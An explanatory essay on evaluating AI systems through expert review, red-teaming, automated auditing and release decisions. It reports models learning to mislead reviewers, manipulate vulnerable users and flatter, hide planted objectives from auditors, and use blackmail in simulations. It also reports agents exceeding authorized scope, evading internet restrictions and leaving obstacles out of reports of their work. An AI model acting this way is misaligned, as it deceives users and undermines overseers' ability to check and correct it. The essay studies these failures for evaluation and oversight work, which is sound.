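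Reviewers also depend on whoever gives them access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says OpenAI's review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Payment can also influence reviewers. METR offered its maintainers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which probably encouraged careful work but also rewarded reviews that would impress other reviewers.

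### When approval becomes the target

The systems reviewed so far had mostly not been trained to win over their reviewers. By contrast, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used rewards meant to reflect human preferences to train models to answer questions about a long text and write programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer.

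After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the models had learned to back wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty code whose errors were hard to spot. The reviewers had seemed adequate before training, and anyone looking only at their approval rate afterward would have thought the models had improved at the tasks.

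A model can also learn to behave badly only where bad behavior is rewarded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Real users might respond differently from simulated ones, but a small random sample could still miss manipulation aimed at so few people.

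Engineers who keep adjusting the chatbot until reviewers stop complaining are also optimizing for approval, and they may remove only the visible signs of a problem. METR raises this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behavior and had not trained against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have rewarded the model for hiding its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model with a clean review behaved well or had hidden its misbehavior.

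Reviewers' standards can change as well. METR expects that open-source maintainers may judge code differently as AI agents write and review more of it. Some of that change could be reasonable, if agents can work with code that people find hard to read. But maintainers may also get used to faults they see every day, which would raise their approval rate even though the code hadn't improved.

### What structure and independence can fix

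Defenders of qualitative review reply that careful procedures solve many of these problems, and some evidence supports this. Without the human patches in its study, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points instead of 24. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same problem, and found no sign of either.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, so that it would not sway them. They agreed with it fairly well. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a task the analysis had flagged, and the two reviews overlapped on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. But the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already picked out as suspicious, so they may have expected to find faults, and they could not find flaws that the filter had missed. Including some tasks that the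 filter had passed would have tested for both problems, much as METR used human patches to test its maintainers.

Independent reviewers are also less useful if they all look for the same things. The three experts who approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified worked independently but still missed many flaws. A better panel for the chatbot might include a doctor, someone who studies manipulation, and a user who once followed its bad advice, since they would probably notice different faults.

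Reviewers who follow a detailed checklist agree more often, but the checklist is then a rubric, and training experiments have shown how models exploit rubrics. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the subjective element from peer review for a related reason, which is that experts are valuable partly because they notice things the form leaves out. A company can avoid some of this tradeoff between consistency and openness by standardizing the procedure but not the criteria. It can hide who produced each answer, collect judgments before reviewers talk to one another, and include cases of known quality, while still letting reviewers object to anything they see.

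Reviewers also need enough time and knowledge. The models in Wen and colleagues' study misled people who had minutes to judge an unfamiliar problem, while the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study had worked on their problems for months and recognized the agents' weak arguments. But those agents had not trained on the experts' verdicts, so it is unclear how long such reviewers would keep recognizing weak arguments from a model that had.

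## Open-ended red-teaming

Expert reviewers mostly examine what a system has already done, while red-teamers try to make it fail in ways that nobody has specified. A fixed adversarial benchmark tests every model on the same hostile prompts. This makes models easier to compare, but the benchmark can't reveal a kind of failure that its creators left out.

Open-ended red-teaming and a fixed set of test prompts can give different results for the same safeguard. Researchers at Anthropic had found that showing a model 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made its output much less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) then had people attack models with and without these examples, and the examples made little difference. The team suspected that the fixed prompts were less adversarial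 than a person holding a conversation.

### Running an exercise

The models in that experiment are very old, but the team described their procedure in unusual detail, so their account is still a good guide to the decisions an organizer has to make.

Organizers first decide what access testers get, which affects what a failure means. A product's filter might block a bad answer from the bare model, while a product that can send email can fail in ways the bare model can't. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six exercises and found that most red teams used a model only through its ordinary programming interface, though some experts got a version without its safeguards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, favors imitating real attacks on whole systems.

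Ganguli and colleagues asked people to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a few example topics. Each attack had to stick to one topic, and the attacker wrote down a plan before starting. The team didn't define "harmful", hoping that loose instructions would encourage creativity. They probably did, but nobody tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, although the training data included code. More specific instructions would have covered this but might have steered everyone toward the organizers' concerns.

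The 324 recruits were American crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Paying by the set rewards speed and makes the number of completed sets a proxy for useful red-teaming. Some workers gamed this proxy by reusing a template and changing a word or two each time. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar problem in crowdsourced exercises generally, where people with 30 to 50 minutes per task concentrate on the failures that are easiest to produce. Expert teams usually get longer, and two of the six exercises continued for six or seven months before release.

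The organizers also have to decide what to record. After each message, the interface showed two possible answers and asked the attacker to choose the more harmful one. Showing two answers gave the attacker two chances to find a failure, and the attacker's choice gave the researchers a labeled pair for training. They collected and published 38,961 attacks.

At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. To check these ratings, the researchers had three other people rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the four raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and the rest as failures. Some of the disagreement probably came from leaving "harmful" undefined. Some attacks also asked for technical information that only a specialist could judge, and the researchers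 didn't know whether their workers had that expertise.

A rating of success also doesn't measure severity. An attacker who wanted a rude joke and got one could reasonably give a 4, while dangerous medical advice that came up by accident might get a 1. To decide what to fix first, a company needs to know how much harm an answer could do and how easily an ordinary user could run into it. Someone then has to be responsible for the repair and checking that it worked. Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell from public reports whether this had happened.

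### Searching for a planted objective

A red team that finds 20 failures doesn't know how many it missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to find out. In their *auditing game*, one team trains a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, and other teams, who don't know the objective, investigate the model. Because the organizers know the objective, they can say for certain which teams found it.

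Human research teams played this game first, but a person who has learned the answer can't play again, and there are too few experts to run it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore repeated the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools to examine the model's internals. The last two were key to winning, and an outside red team that could only chat with the model would have had neither.

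Two later experiments also used planted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to show one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that it had turned into saboteurs.

| What the auditor had to find | Auditor | Found |
|---|---|---|
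| One hidden objective | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| One hidden objective | Many AI agents, with findings combined | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviors | AI agent searching broadly | 7 of 10 |
| Hidden behaviors in 56 models | AI agent that could only chat | About 37% |
| Hidden behaviors in 56 models | AI agent with the best extra tools | Over 50% |
| Three saboteurs | AI auditor alone | 1 of 3 |
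| Three saboteurs | AI auditor, with a person reading the transcripts it scored as most concerning | 3 of 3 |

Combining many agents helped less than one might expect. The whole group did about as well as four independent agents would if somebody could recognize a correct answer among theirs. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and if many fixate on the same idea, adding agents brings the same diminishing returns as adding judges who share errors.

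The agents in *AuditBench* also had trouble using good evidence. Some tools reliably produced clues when researchers tested them in isolation, but an agent might use such a tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, or might follow a false lead. An auditor with access to a tool may therefore still miss what it could reveal.

These detection rates are the closest thing red-teaming has to a measured accuracy, but they probably don't carry over well to real audits. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behavior from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier to find than either, or harder. Behaviors that appear in nearly every conversation were also easy to find, while chatting often failed to reveal a model that flattered only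 people who seemed to work at Anthropic. A company can't apply an average detection rate to its own chatbot without knowing which kind of fault the chatbot has.

The experiments also make the task easier than a real audit in some ways. Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a problem in a normal model. An agent can submit up to ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so a successful audit may include nine wrong guesses. In the hidden-objective game, Anthropic used the same model to develop the agents and to test them, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The result of seven out of ten also comes from a small sample. Even if the ten behaviors were drawn at random from all the behaviors of interest, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 35% to 93%.

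### Automated auditing in practice

In October 2025, Anthropic released *Petri*, an open-source tool that uses a version of this approach. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a financial adviser's assistant that learns it will soon have to recommend riskier investments. An *auditor* model plays the user and invents the files and software that the target model works with. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A *judge* model scores each transcript on 36 qualities, including deception and self-preservation, so that people can read the worst transcripts first.

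Petri's first release came with 111 situations, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor for every situation and as judge for every transcript, so each target had 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores. A human red team could hardly produce this much in a reasonable time, but the coverage is only as broad as the list of situations. Anthropic found that models were good at writing variations on an idea and poor at inventing realistic ideas of their own. Petri therefore automates the conversations better than the search for unknown failures.

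When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores usually had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. But a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-5, for example, gave OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did. Anthropic warns that the standard judge sometimes flags harmless behavior and may miss subtle misbehavior, and recommends that people read a sample of transcripts before relying on it. It also advises against treating the scores as absolute rates, because they depend on how many of the tested situations could have provoked the behavior.

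*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a related tool, compares hand labels for 40 transcripts with the scores of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, and the next best had 0.75. The top figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 11 judges on the same 40 transcripts and had already adjusted the instructions to fix that model's mistakes. It also comes from the tool's own developers, who don't give a false-positive rate. Still, the judge and the people agreed best on very high and very low scores, which matter most for deciding which transcripts to read.

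The tool is most useful when somebody follows up on its findings. While reading transcripts from one Claude model, Anthropic's researchers saw it report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The transcripts alone couldn't explain why, so the researchers guessed at four possible causes and varied each one in turn. Models were generally more likely to report when they had more freedom to act, but hints that made a story sound sinister had a measurable effect on only two of the models tested. Some models even reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean.

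Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations and made the existing ones more realistic, since models can behave differently when they recognize a test. In the new versions, models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but not necessarily because they had become more cautious. Opportunities to misbehave were now buried among ordinary files, and some models didn't notice them. The researchers found this by reading the transcripts, which is another reason not to rely on the scores alone.

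### What a clean result supports

Suppose a red team tries 300 times to get dangerous advice from the chatbot and never succeeds. If the attempts were independent, random trials, the team could say with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below about 1%, just as it could after reading 300 random answers and finding no failures. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no failures.

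Even in this best case, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could give dangerous advice in 10,000 of them. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 clean trials.

Red-team attempts are also not independent. If ten people each try 30 versions of one idea, their attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Ganguli and colleagues' exercise had this problem because of its templates and its 50 prolific workers. Missed failures weaken the result further. If reviewers recognize only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on the failure rate from 300 independent trials doubles to 2%.

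Red-teamers deliberately look for failures instead of sampling at random from what users will type, so the failure rate among ordinary users may be much lower than the red team's. But users may do things that the red team never tried. Most conversations in Ganguli and colleagues' exercise had between one and four exchanges, so the exercise could not reveal a chatbot that gives bad advice only after an hour of talking to a lonely person.

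A low failure rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a red team that makes 300 independent attempts has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who makes 3,000 such attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Planted behaviors also help interpret a clean result. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has a serious hidden fault, and its auditors find 70% of such faults and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 7%. This figure depends heavily on the detection rate. If the auditors would find only 37% of such faults, the chance falls to 14%.

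### The charge of security theater

Many public statements about red-teaming omit the information needed for such calculations. Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and policymakers often use the term to reassure people without saying what anyone tested. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition didn't specify who should test, what they should look for, or what should happen afterward. Feffer and colleagues say that treating such a vague practice as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater."

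The six exercises they reviewed support much of this criticism. The organizers usually set broad goals such as finding "harmful" behavior, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of failures. No organizers reported the full cost of their exercise, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how thorough each one was or what repeating it would take. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Internal teams may have an interest in release, while external teams can recommend a delay but usually cannot impose one.

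Feffer and colleagues also classified 104 research papers by the risks they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues think researchers put too much effort into the first group. This seems debatable, because disputed harms can still be serious, but the disputed definitions do make a simple count of "failures found" hard to interpret.

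Their evidence is also limited because they found the six exercises through public reports, and companies may do more careful work in private. Releasing a model after finding problems may be reasonable if the developer fixes them first. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to treating red-teaming as a guarantee of safety than to using it to discover problems.

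Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions that organizers should answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model they are testing, whether the red team's resources match those of a real attacker, and who will see the report. Organizers have since answered some of them. Microsoft's account of red-teaming 100 products uses an explicit scheme for describing who might cause a failure and how. Petri's test situations are public, so anyone can see what they were designed to find. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models with some safeguards turned off, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook a model's problems, though it has interests of its own.

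In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to give outsiders more reason to trust the results. These changes make the search easier to inspect, but they give the searchers no say over a release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field still concentrates on technical flaws in models and neglects the critical thinking about a whole plan that red-teaming involved in the military and in cybersecurity.

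### When a finding becomes a fixed test

Suppose a red-teamer finds that the chatbot encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine if they say they have already made up their minds. The company first needs to know whether this was a fluke. It can rerun the conversation, then vary the medicine, the user's age and the wording.

*Bloom* automates this step. A researcher describes a behavior, and AI models write scenarios that might bring it out, act them out with the target model, and score the results from 1 to 10. The share of conversations that score at least 7 is the *elicitation rate*. In a test on ten planted behaviors, the tool clearly distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

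The company can now run these scenarios on every new version of the chatbot as a *regression test*, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. The test has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other metric, including that its results depend on details of the setup. When Gupta and colleagues changed which model played the user, the gap between the altered and normal models on one behavior shrank from about 6 points to 1. A company that upgraded its simulated user could therefore see the elicitation rate fall even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

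In the last step, engineers train the chatbot on the scenarios or data like them. This is often right, because dangerous advice should be fixed once it is found, but the company can then no longer use the scenarios as an independent check.

Ganguli and colleagues likewise used the pairs of answers from attacks on one model to train a reward model for harmlessness, then trained new models to score well on it. By that score, larger trained models were steadily harder to attack. The attackers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy and may have hidden a real improvement, but the clearest progress was on the measure the models had been trained to optimize.

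In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a hidden behavior from synthetic documents admitted it in about 51% of tests before the researchers trained them to keep quiet. The most effective training reduced this to about 2%, but the models still had the behavior, and other auditing methods also became less effective against them. The researchers intended this result, but a developer trying to remove the behavior could easily produce it by accident by rewarding the model only for what it said about itself.

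The company should therefore keep some of the scenarios about medicine out of training. An open-ended search by a new red team that knows nothing about the earlier finding would be an even more informative held-back test of the repair, because the team might discover that the chatbot now gives good advice about medicine but still encourages people to skip surgery.

### Whether new findings keep coming

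Each finding is useful only until the flaw it exposed is repaired, so the defense works over the long run only if people keep discovering new flaws. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, shows when a particular search is becoming unlikely to find new types of attack. If a red team sorts 500 successful attacks into types and 25 of the types appear only once, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is about 25/500, or 5%.

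The estimate assumes that the search continues as before, but a different group may try different attacks. When Ganguli and colleagues informally attacked their own models, they found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the 38,961 in their published data. Recruiting a few people with new ideas may therefore reveal more than paying the same crowd for another 10,000 attempts.

Automation has made it much faster to try out an idea for a test. Anthropic used Petri to rebuild one evaluation in about 15 minutes, when the original had taken more than an afternoon. But people still supply most of the ideas, and repair is getting faster too. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced A3, an agent that fixes safety failures with little human help. If models get good at repairing known faults before they get good at coming up with new ones to test for, developers could run out of tests they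 haven't trained on while many faults remain.

Some evidence suggests that open-ended red-teaming is still finding new failures. Earlier experiments placed leading models in simulated situations where some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a follow-up study that used Petri to explore a wider range of simulated workplaces found other harmful behavior. These results don't show whether new failures were becoming rarer or harder to find.

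If the red team stops finding faults, the company will have to work out why. The chatbot may have improved, the red team may have run out of ideas, or training may have taught the chatbot to hide its faults from this kind of search. To help tell these explanations apart, the company can plant faults in a copy of the chatbot. If the red team misses most of them, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

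## Release decisions in which testers and metrics disagreed

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to weigh benchmark scores, user ratings, experts' impressions and red-team reports that disagree. Companies seldom publish how they made these decisions. OpenAI did so in May 2025, after releasing and then withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time.

The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring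 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How the rewards changed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

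Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, while the click-based reward scores it 3 points above. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 1 point lower overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, it scores half a point higher. Changing the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favors.

Testing each change separately may not reveal this. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments individually and then combines them. The changes in this update, which also included better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. With any two changes the honest answer still scores higher, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI called its explanation an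 early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the clicks.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, who worked on the gold-model experiments and thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT users who click are rating answers to their own prompts, and someone who has just described a business plan with excitement may not reward a chatbot for explaining why the plan will fail.

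### What the release checks found

OpenAI's account describes the evidence it had before the launch and some evidence it lacked.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior | Counted in favor |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | OpenAI's stated reason for launching |
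| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | Considered, then overruled |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported | Could block a launch |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behavior | Not reported | Mostly tracked progress |
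| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None | None |

OpenAI launched an update that had good scores and happy test users despite a few experts' subjective concerns, and later called this "the wrong call." The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

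The A/B test was probably the most misleading evidence, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad. Testing the model on more users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of its popularity, but still would not have measured the quality of its advice.

An experiment later that year supports this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with sycophantic or less sycophantic models. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, but they also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A model that gives worse advice can therefore score higher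 on both ratings and repeat use.

None of the offline evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's checks produced hundreds of signals, and argues that so many measurements can make researchers think they have measured everything important. If 99 signals each count as +1 and the testers' concern counts as −10, the average is still +0.89. OpenAI doesn't say that it averaged its evidence this way. But hundreds of tests that don't measure sycophancy give little reason to dismiss a tester who may have noticed it.

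OpenAI overlooked sycophancy even though its employees had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. However, none of this work had become a release test, and OpenAI had not told its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy.

The testers did not clearly identify it either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and a complaint that a model feels slightly off is hard to act on. OpenAI could have collected the conversations that bothered the testers and compared how the old and new versions answered the same prompts. It doesn't say in its account whether it tried this.

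### How much weight a vague objection deserves

One objection to blaming OpenAI for ignoring its testers is that their doubts became public only because the launch went badly. If testers had expressed similar doubts about several earlier updates that turned out well, overruling them again might have been reasonable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but its account doesn't include how often testers had objected to them.

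Lambert gives some support to this objection, noting that models often seem odd before release and that the cause can be very hard to find. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely, and OpenAI's o3 had impressive new abilities but also new hallucinations. He also wonders whether the sycophantic GPT-4o was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. A company that blocked every model its testers found odd would probably block some good ones.

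The value of a tester's objection depends on how often testers raise false alarms. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault and testers object to 60% of those.

| Share of good updates to which testers object | Chance that an update they object to has a serious fault |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% |

In the last row, an objection provides no information, because testers object to good and bad updates equally often. OpenAI couldn't have estimated the false-alarm rate from a handful of updates. Even if its testers had raised no objection to four good ones, the false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

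News reports can't supply the missing figure either, because the public is unlikely to hear about it when a company delays a good model over a false alarm, or ignores an objection and nothing goes wrong. The GPT-4o case is good evidence that a model trained partly on users' approval can pass a test of users' approval while hands-on testers notice something the test misses. It doesn't show how common this is, or how often testers are right when they disagree with the metrics.

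OpenAI didn't need to know this rate exactly to make a better decision. If an objection means a 25% chance of a serious fault, holding the update back is worthwhile as long as a bad launch would do more than three times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a short delay would probably have done little harm, while a bad launch could harm some of the many people who were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

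The company could also give testers' objections more force without giving every tester a veto. If ten testers each wrongly and independently object to 5% of good updates, at least one will object to 40% of good updates. Requiring two objections reduces this to about 9%, but it could also suppress a warning from the only person who noticed a real problem. It might be better to let one objection start an investigation and have someone outside the team that built the update decide when the team has answered it. This would also put less pressure on engineers to win over the testers.

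### The promised remedy and a new metric

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good, and it planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers could give more detailed feedback than a click, but they may not resemble the chatbot's other users.

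OpenAI's commitment to block releases over qualitative signals was a real change, because it addressed a case in which every available metric might be wrong. But the company didn't specify who could block a release on these grounds or how serious a concern had to be. Outsiders rarely learn what testers thought, so they would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had kept its commitment.

OpenAI soon made the new sycophancy metric a training target. According to its system card for GPT-5, the safety testing report published with the model in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

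The results from real conversations suggest that GPT-5 had learned more than how to answer the test prompts. But if OpenAI used similar graders for training and measurement, both might detect excessive praise and miss an answer that politely leaves out the main problem with a user's plan. A held-back metric, such as experts' judgments of whether the advice was sound, could show whether this happened.

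Independent studies from 2025 show that sycophancy extended beyond one GPT-4o update. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models alongside its own that summer, every model except o3 showed some sycophancy toward simulated users. Anthropic ran its tests before GPT-5 came out, so they can't show whether training on the new metric worked.

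OpenAI also faced pressure in the other direction when some users found GPT-5 too formal. Within about a week of its release, the company made the model warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That may well have been true, but the change could easily have made the model more flattering, and OpenAI was checking for this with a metric it had already used in training.

Later reports put more emphasis on related harms. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings on deception toward users, hallucination and mental health, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may measure it under another heading, but the public would need a consistently reported score to know whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

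### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standard for staying within the scope and permissions of a task, and for telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report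 that Rai (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

These two results seem to have been the decisive evidence. Jain's explanation doesn't mention hands-on testers, so the conflict was apparently between metrics. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness," the tendency to stop before finishing a task. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

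Improving one of these behaviors can easily worsen the other. An agent that works around obstacles will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect. If OpenAI had measured only completed tasks, it might have counted working around those restrictions as progress. With a separate test for staying within scope, it could detect the problem. In April 2025, it had no release test that could detect the harm caused by pleasing users.

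In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorized scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model before GPT-6.1, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluations that GPT-6.1 did worse on may or may not have included this test.

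In 2025, OpenAI used tests of deception mostly to track progress. By September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* described alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before employees could use it, and misleading reports to users were one of the stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI had apparently begun to let measured behavior block a model, as it promised after the GPT-4o update. The GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would also block a model that only its testers disliked.

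Circumstances probably made it easier for OpenAI to delay the release. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been unusually risky for the company that week. With less outside pressure, OpenAI might have released the model despite the same test results.

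Most news reports about the decision also rely on Jain's statements, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Jain gave no scores or threshold publicly, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short. Like the GPT-4o case, this one shows that a particular kind of decision can happen, but not how often it does. A company has little reason to announce that it has held back a model nobody was expecting.

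### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a model for complex professional work, released days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 had regressed and to continue reinforcement learning on the underlying model. If GPT-6.2 came from this work, the tests that blocked GPT-6.1 may have influenced GPT-6.2's training, which would make passing them less informative.

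OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception." According to the card's main findings, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

This resembles one of the two problems that OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1, so a decline in honest reporting doesn't automatically block a release. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have thought that the model's other improvements outweighed it. Jain had said that safety and alignment decisions involve trade-offs, and weighing them case by case is reasonable. But if OpenAI doesn't set the acceptable level before testing, it can more easily justify accepting a bad result when competitive pressure is high.

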